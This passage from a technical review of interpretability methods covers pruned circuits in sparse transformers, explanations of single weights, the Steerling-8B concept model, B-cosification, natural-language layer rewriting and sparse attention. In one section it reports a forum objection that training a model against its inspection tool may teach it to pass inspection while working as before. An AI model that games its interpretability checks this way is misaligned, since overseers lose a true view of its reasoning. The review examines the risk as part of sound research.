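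Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. On the pronoun task, the full model attended from the last token to the name. One pruned circuit instead attended evenly over the sentence, and succeeded because the channels it copied were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning. A different node detected questions only in the pruned model.

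The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him", meaning Leo. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is correct, or the one that doesn't match the second, which is a shortcut. With two male names, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the shortcut gives "her". The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender pairs.

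Like Heumann's first decompiled version of *Modern Warfare 2*, these circuits were plausible but unfaithful.

One cause may be a step that rescales activations to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the nodes, the total shrinks and the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori froze the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender pairs better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem. A commenter who had seen similar results elsewhere suggested another cause, which is that many nodes cancel each other out, so an algorithm that can choose which ones to remove can produce almost any result. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off, so that circuits are tested against the worst choice.

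Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The results also don't apply exactly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. But with averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

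Gao and colleagues had already admitted that their circuits were not fully faithful. A strict test, *causal scrubbing*, would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it has on other texts, not just its average. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass.

The critique most weakens the figure of 16, because that figure depends on pruning. The team pruned dense and sparse models in the same way, so sparse circuits are probably smaller, but nobody knows whether faithful ones would be 16 times smaller. The bracket-counting explanation is better supported because it correctly predicted mistakes by an unpruned model.

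### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to examine individual weights instead of looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text in a model's training data.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_r the loss with it restored where the rule applies, then

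recovery = 1 − (L_r − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

They repeated the calculation with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. For instance, a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 give a score of 0.8. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of all tokens, since such rules could pass just by being broad.

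The strictest version repeated the test on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from each model's MLPs.

| Model | Type | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
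| Pythia-70M | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one did about six times as well. The percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rate by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros as explained. About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zeros, so if 15% of the nonzero weights pass, about 99.15% of all weights count as explained. The other 85% of the nonzero weights matter more to a reader who wants to know what the model does.

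Some of those may have a clear purpose that the rules couldn't express. A rule can look back only eight tokens and can't refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person. Such limits can greatly lower a weight's score. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could look back.

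The method can also reveal detail that a neuron's overall activity does not show. One neuron in OpenAI's model appears simply to detect numbers, but separate weights among its nine nonzero input weights respond to numbers of one, two and three digits. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Cheaper routes to sparsity

Later researchers have looked for ways to get readable parts with less extra compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activations rather than weights, so that only the few most active neurons in each MLP (eight in the main model) can pass anything on. Most of its neurons appear to have a single meaning, and they form compact circuits. Loss follows a power law in network width and sparsity, which implies that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. However, the connections between neurons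 can still be dense, so this design gives up the guarantee of sparse connections, which Gao values most.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model instead. It approximates each table of weights by the product of two sparser tables. This creates a new set of units between the two tables, each of which connects to a few inputs and a few outputs. Applying the method to all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. A short round of further training that adjusted only the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44.

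Yan and colleagues trained a model with OpenAI's method, with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, and it reached 3.45. Training it took 2.9 billion tokens, while the conversion took 21 million, less than 1% as many. The 21 million excludes GPT-2's original training, which someone else had already paid for. The two models' circuits were about equally compact on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt its performance, or even improved it, so they failed a test that the converted model's circuits passed.

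This is a strong result for conversion, but both models in the comparison were much less sparse than OpenAI's most readable ones. About 68% of their weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's, so their neurons still had far more connections than those in the string-closing circuit.

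## Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts

OpenAI's sparse transformers take so much compute because the whole network has to be readable. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, leaves the transformer dense and makes only the last step before the output readable, which adds far less compute. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from named concepts such as "Risk and Danger", unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The company published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from Guide Labs, which has raised $9 million and has an interest in good results.

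### Concept bottleneck models

Steerling-8B is a very large *concept bottleneck model*, the same design as the bird classifier that scores wing colour and beak shape. The classifier's second part picks the species. If it uses a weighted sum of the concept scores, a user can see how much each concept counted towards each species. Every training photograph needs labels for its species and its concepts, and training reduces a separate loss for errors in each.

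These two losses can conflict. Suppose two species both have red wings. The concept loss stays low as long as "red wings" gets a high score for both. But the species loss falls if the network gives one species 0.97 and the other 0.99, because the second part can then use the difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this *concept leakage*, meaning that a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. When Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020, they addressed this by training the second part on the true concept labels, so it never learned to use anything else.

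No list of concepts covers everything a text might need, so in 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and other researchers added a second, unlabelled set. The model learns these concepts on its own during training, with a penalty for duplicating the labelled ones. Steerling-8B also uses both sets.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often spans a whole phrase. The design also makes blanking out a word in the prompt a fair test of how much that word mattered, because blanked-out words appeared throughout the model's training. The concept module works with either kind of model.

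At each position, 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output step, which has a list of 4,096 weights, W_y, for each token y. The token's score is h·W_y, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

A small network gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learned in training. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results gives k̂. Another 101,196 unlabelled concepts produce û in the same way, and the remainder, ε, is whatever is left. The final model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time. The score of token y is then

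ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

and the first two terms divide further into one contribution for each concept.

Suppose, for example, that h = (2, 1) and the weights for the token "tenant" are (1, 2). The ordinary score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The labelled concept "renting" has direction (2, 0) and activation 0.5, so it contributes (1, 0) to h and adds 1 to the score. An unlabelled concept with direction (1, 1) and activation 0.8 contributes (0.8, 0.8) and adds 2.4. The remainder, (0.2, 0.2), adds 0.6, so the total is again 4.

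The sum is exact because the remainder makes up any difference, as the error terms do in Anthropic's attribution graphs. The sum would be just as exact with random directions, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. After training, the three parts add up to the h that the transformer produced, so the module leaves the output unchanged unless somebody edits a concept. Its main effect is on training, which pushes the transformer towards hidden states that the concepts can account for.

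### Where the labels came from

The labelled concepts needed labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, far too many for people to write, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to produce them.

1. The company cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 tokens long, and had a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, describe each chunk with 10 to 15 short tags.
2. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them different. A clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, and Mistral rated how coherent each group was. About 17,000 failed.
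3. Mistral named the surviving groups and merged near-duplicates. That left about 33,600 topics, to which Guide Labs added some 130 labels for tone, demographic groups and safety-related content.
4. A smaller network learned from 2.3 million chunks to assign the labels, then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

Mistral also rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in chunks the smaller network had not seen. The average was 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present, so a typical label is related to the text but not central to it. The labels derive from Mistral's own tags, which could have inflated its ratings, but people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

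Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For 34 concepts, eight raters saw the words most closely associated with the concept and scored several names without knowing who had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, only 55% of responses judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. So the names are good, at least when the words form a recognisable concept. But the study concerned words in the training text, and a good name for those words doesn't guarantee that the trained model's activation represents the same concept.

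### What the extra training terms do

Steerling-8B's training loss adds three terms to the usual one for predicting text. The *concept loss* compares the labelled activations with Atlas's labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once,

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T),

where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The formula leaves some slack, because 150 tokens with an activation of only 0.02 each give 0.95. A faint activation all the way through a chunk can satisfy it as well as a strong one in the right place.

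The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled concepts to cover what the labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The *independence loss* penalises correlations between k̂ and û, so that the two sets don't repeat each other. This penalty detects only linear relationships, so the two sets could still share information nonlinearly.

Guide Labs also used a weaker version of Koh's remedy for leakage. Early in training, the true labels always replace the model's own concept activations, and later they do so only half the time. The model has to train on its own activations because no labels are available when it is in use. In a trial with a smaller model, the concepts scored about 2.6 out of 5 for how well they matched their names when the replacement rate fell to zero, compared with 3.7 when it stayed at a half. Guide Labs still reduced the rate to zero in the last stage of training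 Steerling-8B, where the score remained high, at 3.77.

### Cost and benchmark scores

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 320 chips, or 161,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $320,000. Training then continued on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, for a total of 1.35 trillion.

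*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
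| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its rivals' average, and the August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim. The claim is roughly right, since the six rivals average 57.8 and Steerling-8B scores 11% lower. It scores 14% below LLaMA3 and 23% below OLMo 2. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14% to 44% during the extra training on mathematics.

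The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so most of them should score higher even if Steerling-8B had no concept module. They also had different training data, and most of their scores come from their own developers, who may have run the tests differently. Independent results would help, but Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod who tried the model, found no third-party benchmarks in March (*Can You See What's Inside?*, 2026).

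### Whether the cost is small and fixed

To isolate the effect of the concept module, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had the module. They did this at three sizes, for both left-to-right and diffusion models. Within each pair, average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same as training went on. At equal compute, the concept models had a modestly higher loss, which Ismail and colleagues called a "fixed tax".

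The technical report describes a bigger study of models with 10 million to 5 billion weights. For each type of model, Guide Labs fitted the curve L = aC^b, where C is the compute and L is the lowest loss any model reached with that much compute. It also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and concluded that the module causes a "small, fixed" offset.

| Type of model | Exponent b | Loss with unlimited compute |
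|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

If the concept module raised the loss by a fixed percentage, the exponents would be equal. Instead, the fits imply that each tenfold increase in compute improves the concept models' loss relative to the ordinary models' by about 2% for left-to-right models and 4% for diffusion models, and that the concept models eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Guide Labs offers a more believable explanation, which is that the concept list is the same size in every model and makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest one, so the smallest models do unusually badly and the curve looks too steep. If so, the exponents can't show that the offset stays fixed either.

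The estimates for unlimited compute are harder to believe. They are supposed to reflect how unpredictable text is, which a concept module cannot change, yet adding one lowers the estimate for left-to-right models by more than a third. The module also raises the fitted rate at which the best model size grows with compute for left-to-right models. Its effect on that rate for diffusion models is unclear. The rate without concepts is 0.632, but an appendix gives the rate with concepts as 0.686 in the text, which would be an increase, and 0.503 in the table, which would be a decrease.

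The sweeps were also small. Guide Labs describes them as covering three orders of magnitude, but the compute budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models. The two sets have nearly matching budgets at only three points, about 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 760 times the largest of these, and has no ordinary counterpart. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

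Guide Labs plots the losses at the shared budgets but doesn't list them or convert the gap into a compute penalty. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in compute. With an exponent of −0.06, a model whose loss is 5% too high needs 1.05^(1/0.06), or about 2.3 times, as much compute to catch up, while a 1% gap needs only 1.2 times. Either penalty would be small compared with the one for weight-sparse transformers. The near-identical benchmark scores of the smaller pairs make a very large penalty unlikely, but nobody has measured it for a model of 8 billion weights.

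### What stays opaque

The module shows how concepts turn into an output score. The part of the model that determines which concepts are active is a transformer as dense as any other, and it holds about 96% of the weights. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

One of its own examples shows how much this leaves out. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, Steerling-8B warned against it, and the concepts that contributed most to one part of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These concepts identify the answer's topic but don't explain why the model advised against the idea. Since the concepts are computed after all 32 transformer layers, "Risk and Danger" might be active because those layers had already selected the word "risk".

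#### The 0.876 figure

Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the finished model. For each prediction, this is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over a set of test predictions. The unlabelled concepts count in full. In the "tenant" example the result would be 3.4/4, or 0.85, although the labelled concept supplied only a quarter of the score. The labelled share may be lower still in practice. When Morishige ran the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" through the February release, labelled concepts accounted for 7% to 18% at each token. That is a single sentence, but Guide Labs gives no separate figure for labelled concepts to set against it.

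Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' share of a score. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concept contribution is then 0.9, even though half of the final score of 2 comes from the remainder.

People can sometimes work out what the unlabelled concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that respond to British spelling, typing errors and "you" in six languages, and says that thousands more are easy to find. Those would still be a small part of the 101,196 unlabelled concepts. Naming them is also retrofit work, much like labelling the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

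The model also still has superposition, although Guide Labs suggests it doesn't. Every concept has its own direction, but 33,732 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions must overlap. The unlabelled concepts are more crowded because, to save memory, the company built all their directions from 256 basic ones, leaving almost 400 concepts for each dimension.

#### Why the remainder is still there

The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. Guide Labs later compared versions with and without the remainder in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without it, the loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers to each question, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Guide Labs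 kept the remainder, partly because it didn't know how the damage would grow with scale.

This casts some doubt on the claim of a fixed tax, which the company first made about the design without a remainder. However, Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. These results can both be true if the remainder matters more during training than afterwards. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also less sensitive than loss, the measure that showed GPT-4's autoencoder had left something out.

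### Steering with concepts

A user can steer Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to its hidden states. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining concepts this way. Morishige steered the model towards "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" on a prompt about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment. The unsteered model wrote about location and nearby schools, while the steered model wrote about evictions and paying rent on time. At steering strengths of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repetition.

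Guide Labs measured steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, with a test modelled on *AxBench*. The company scored each answer by the harmonic mean of two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the answer expressed the concept and one for how well it read.

| Stage of training | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
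| After pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Finished model | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but prompting produced much better text and a higher combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the fact that the model had never been given an injected concept in training, and added short training phases in which it had to respond to one. The finished model's combined score with steering is still slightly below the earlier prompting score. There is no prompting score for the finished model, but it would probably also be higher than the earlier one.

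Guide Labs describes steering as a simple edit, but the method it tested is more complicated, which may explain these difficulties. If the method only changed one concept's term in the final sum, the effect could be calculated in advance. But it also adds the concept's direction at earlier layers, where the effect depends on how the opaque transformer responds.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason for caution about those layers. He trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. His experiments used ordinary models, and the findings don't apply to the arithmetic at Steerling-8B's output, which is linear by design. But nothing in its earlier layers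 rules out the same behaviour.

Removing a concept turned out to need care even at the output. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing from the scores, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, as intended. But "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been holding them down. The company's solution is to subtract only from words that the concept favours. If a concept's direction adds a to a word's score, the new score is

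ℓ − s × max(a, 0),

where s is the strength of the suppression.

### Whether the labels describe what drives the model

Soon after the release, simulus posted a note titled *Steerling-8B* in *simulus shortform*, a series on the forum LessWrong, objecting to training the activations to match concept labels. Simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to pass inspection while working as before. It would then look interpretable even though the concepts on display had no causal effect on its decisions.

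The last part of the objection is too strong if taken literally. The labelled activations feed into the output score, and Morishige's experiment with tenants and landlords shows that injecting a concept can change the text in the expected way. A better objection is that an activation can affect the output and still represent something other than the labelled concept.

Guide Labs acknowledges that this can happen and calls it concept leakage. In its example, an activation labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but the label would be incomplete. To limit leakage, the company uses the concept loss to keep activations close to their labels and substitutes the true labels during training. Neither method fully prevents leakage, because an activation can match its label closely and still carry extra information in its decimals,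 as with the red wings, and because the model was using only its own activations by the end of training.

None of the company's four measures of interpretability tests directly for leakage. The name-matching score of 3.77 shows that most concepts favour suitable words, at least as judged by Mistral. Guide Labs also reports that the model detects labelled concepts with an AUC of 0.962, but a leaky activation could score just as high. A direct test would check whether the "sports" activation predicts gender better than the "sports" label does. Morishige noticed a possible mismatch without looking for one. The strongest labelled concept at the word "Python" concerned data types, not the programming language.

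Guide Labs argues that a fixed list of concepts at least makes explanations comparable between training runs, whereas the equally accurate models in a Rashomon set might otherwise each need a different explanation. Leakage limits this advantage too, because the same concept name could cover different information in two runs. A bank checking whether the model had used a borrower's sex could not rely on a zero for that concept, because the information might have reached the output through another labelled concept, an unlabelled one or the remainder.

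## Converting networks that are already trained

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from random weights. Conversion avoids that expense by starting from a network that is already trained. The converted network then replaces the original, but the changes may have damaged what it had learned.

### B-cosification

The best-developed conversion method, B-cosification, changes the weighted sum, w·x, that each neuron computes from its inputs, x, and its weights, w. A B-cos neuron computes

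|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w·x),

where cos(x, w) is 1 if the inputs and weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 the first factor disappears and the neuron is an ordinary one. With B = 2 it responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights.

If a neuron has weights (1, 0), the input (5, 0) points in the same direction as the weights and gives an output of 5. The input (3, 4) has the same length, but its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. An ordinary neuron would output 3.

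The output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, except that the weights now depend on the input. In the second case they are (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. A whole layer therefore multiplies its input by a table of numbers that is fixed once the image is fixed. Multiplying the tables for all the layers together gives a single table, W(x), and the network's output is exactly

y = W(x)x.

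The score for "goldfinch" is the sum of each pixel's contribution, and a user can display these contributions as a picture.

An ordinary ReLU network already computes W(x)x + b(x), because each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0. The term b(x) comes from the biases and can't be attributed to any pixel. Without biases, the summary W(x) would be exact here too, but a picture of it would look mostly like noise. Raising B makes the picture readable, because training then pushes the weights to align with patterns that matter for the task.

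#### What changes in the network

Researchers originally had to train B-cos networks from scratch. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed how to start from existing image classifiers. They make three changes:

- The first layer takes six colour channels (red, green, blue and their opposites), which lets the summary appear in colour. Each old weight w becomes w/2 for the colour and −w/2 for its opposite, so the layer's output stays the same.
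- They remove all the biases.
- They raise B from 1 to 2.

Only removing the biases and raising B change what the network computes, and further training repairs the damage. Making both changes at once worked about as well as introducing them gradually.

To test the explanations, they put nine photographs of different things in a 3 × 3 grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right photograph. An even spread would score 11%. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image), scored 21% before conversion and 88% after. Both changes were necessary, since the score was 47% with the biases left in and 34% with B left at 1.

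#### Accuracy and training cost

The team converted four convolutional networks and eight vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The table gives half of these networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The speedup is how much sooner the converted network matched a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 passes through the data.

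| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 (newer weights) | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0 |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 1.6 |
| ViTc-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never matched |

Over all twelve, converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than those trained from scratch and almost exactly as accurate as the originals. The average speedup was 5.2 times, but this figure excludes two large transformers that never caught up and doesn't count the original training.

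Some of the gains in accuracy come from the additional training. When Arya and colleagues removed ResNet-18's biases and trained it further with B still at 1, its accuracy rose by about a point, roughly half of the improvement in the table. The most accurate original network, a version of ResNet-50, had the largest loss, 3.6 points. Its lead came from longer training on more heavily altered images, and conversion removed much of that lead.

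Explanations improved in every case, by 66 to 71 points for the convolutional networks and by 33 to 47 points for the transformers, which were tested on an easier 2 × 2 grid. In tests on two of the convolutional networks, the built-in summaries also located objects better than six retrofit methods applied to the original networks.

Conversion matters most for models that few groups could afford to train again, such as CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with written descriptions. The team converted a version of CLIP's image network by training it to reproduce the original's outputs. Accuracy at classifying everyday photographs using only the class names fell from 51.5% to 47.2%. On specialised images, the better of two converted versions scored 39.0%, against the original's 45.2%. With a small classifier trained on top, the gap for everyday photographs shrank to about one point, so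 the converted network had kept most of the information.

#### Pixels, not steps

The summary shows which pixels counted towards an answer but not which steps the network took, because multiplying the tables together merges all the layers into one. A user can see that a goldfinch's wing raised the score, but not whether the network first detected stripes, then feathers, then a wing. In a vision transformer, the summary also takes the attention patterns as given, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do.

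W(x) divides one image's score exactly among its pixels, but it can't be used to predict how the score would change if the image changed, because W(x) would change too. In the example above, the input (3, 4) gave 1.8, and the second number's listed contribution was 0 × 4 = 0. Removing that number makes the input (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second number had therefore lowered the output by 1.2, despite its listed contribution of zero.

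#### B-cos language models

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to BERT and two similar models that classify text. Accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. Removing the words that the built-in explanations ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by 14.6 points more, on average, than doing the same with the best retrofitted explanations of the ordinary models. Five annotators also found the built-in explanations easier to understand.

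The conversion worsened the model's tendency to flag too many posts containing the word "black" as toxic. People had labelled 49% of these test posts as toxic. The ordinary model flagged 53% of them, and the converted model flagged 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. A higher B makes the model depend on fewer words, and some of those words are misleading. The explanations make this easier to notice, but somebody still has to check them. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how well the method would work for models that write text.

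### Rewriting a layer in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of the research group EleutherAI tried to make a network's units readable as sentences. They replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, the same kind of sparse imitation used in circuit tracing. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 could be active at a time.

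A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from passages that activated it. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a new passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. After some rescaling, these ratings replaced the latents' real values, and Pythia used them to finish its prediction. If the explanations were complete, Pythia would predict almost as well as it did with the transcoder. This is a much harder test than checking whether a description picks out typical examples, and it is more like recompiling decompiled code. It also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 passages required 327 million ratings.

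The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to about the level it had reached after a quarter of its training. Simulating every latent from its explanation raised the loss to that of a version 10% to 15% of the way through training. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as much damage, so using the 32,768 explanations was little better than removing the layer. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave similar results.

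#### Why vague explanations failed

The explanations were too broad, and with so many latents, even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real activations. On average, the simulator correctly identified about 80% of inactive latents. For any token, 32,736 latents should be inactive, so a 20% error rate wrongly activates about 6,500 of them, compared with the 32 that should be active. To keep false alarms below the number of real activations, the simulator would have to be right about inactive latents more than 99.9% of the time.

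Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each latent was active about as often as it really is. This removed most of the false activations, but also many correct ones. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. With an idealised rescaling that used the real distribution instead of an estimate from a sample, the rewritten model did beat deletion, so part of the failure was due to calibration.

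The way the explanations were written probably contributed. A model that sees only passages where a latent is active can describe what they have in common, but it has no examples of similar passages where the latent is inactive. It might describe a latent that responds only to baseball scores as "words about sport", which fits every passage it saw. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the model pairs of closely related latents to bring out their differences.

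Even if the experiment had succeeded, much of the layer would still have consisted of numerical weights. The experiment replaced only the half of the transcoder that determines which latents are active. The half that turns those latents into an output kept its weights, as did a linear path that bypasses the latents.

### Making attention sparse

Attention patterns are one of the gaps in circuit tracing, because a dense model can pass the same information between two tokens through dozens of attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) trained existing models further until very few attention links between tokens remained.

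They put a gate on every link between two tokens in every head. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where q is the query at one token, k is the key at the other, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little through. Training reduces

(expected number of open gates) + λ × (loss − τ),

where τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. The algorithm raises λ when the loss is above τ and lowers it when the loss is below, so it keeps closing gates for as long as the model can afford it.

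| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

At $2 per chip-hour, converting OLMo would cost about $670. The original models didn't get the same further training, so sparsity may hurt performance somewhat more than the losses indicate. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, both the original and the converted model got the further training, and they were equally good at finding facts in long texts.

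The remaining links are much easier to follow. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, the researchers needed 61 attention heads to explain 90% of its preference for the right answer in the original model, but only 9 in the sparse model. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Working out which heads carried each arrow in an attribution graph took minutes rather than hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

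However, these circuits belong to the converted model. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2. Within matching heads, the links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for unrelated heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise itself. But a company therefore can't study a converted copy of its model and assume that the original works the same way. It would have to deploy the converted model.

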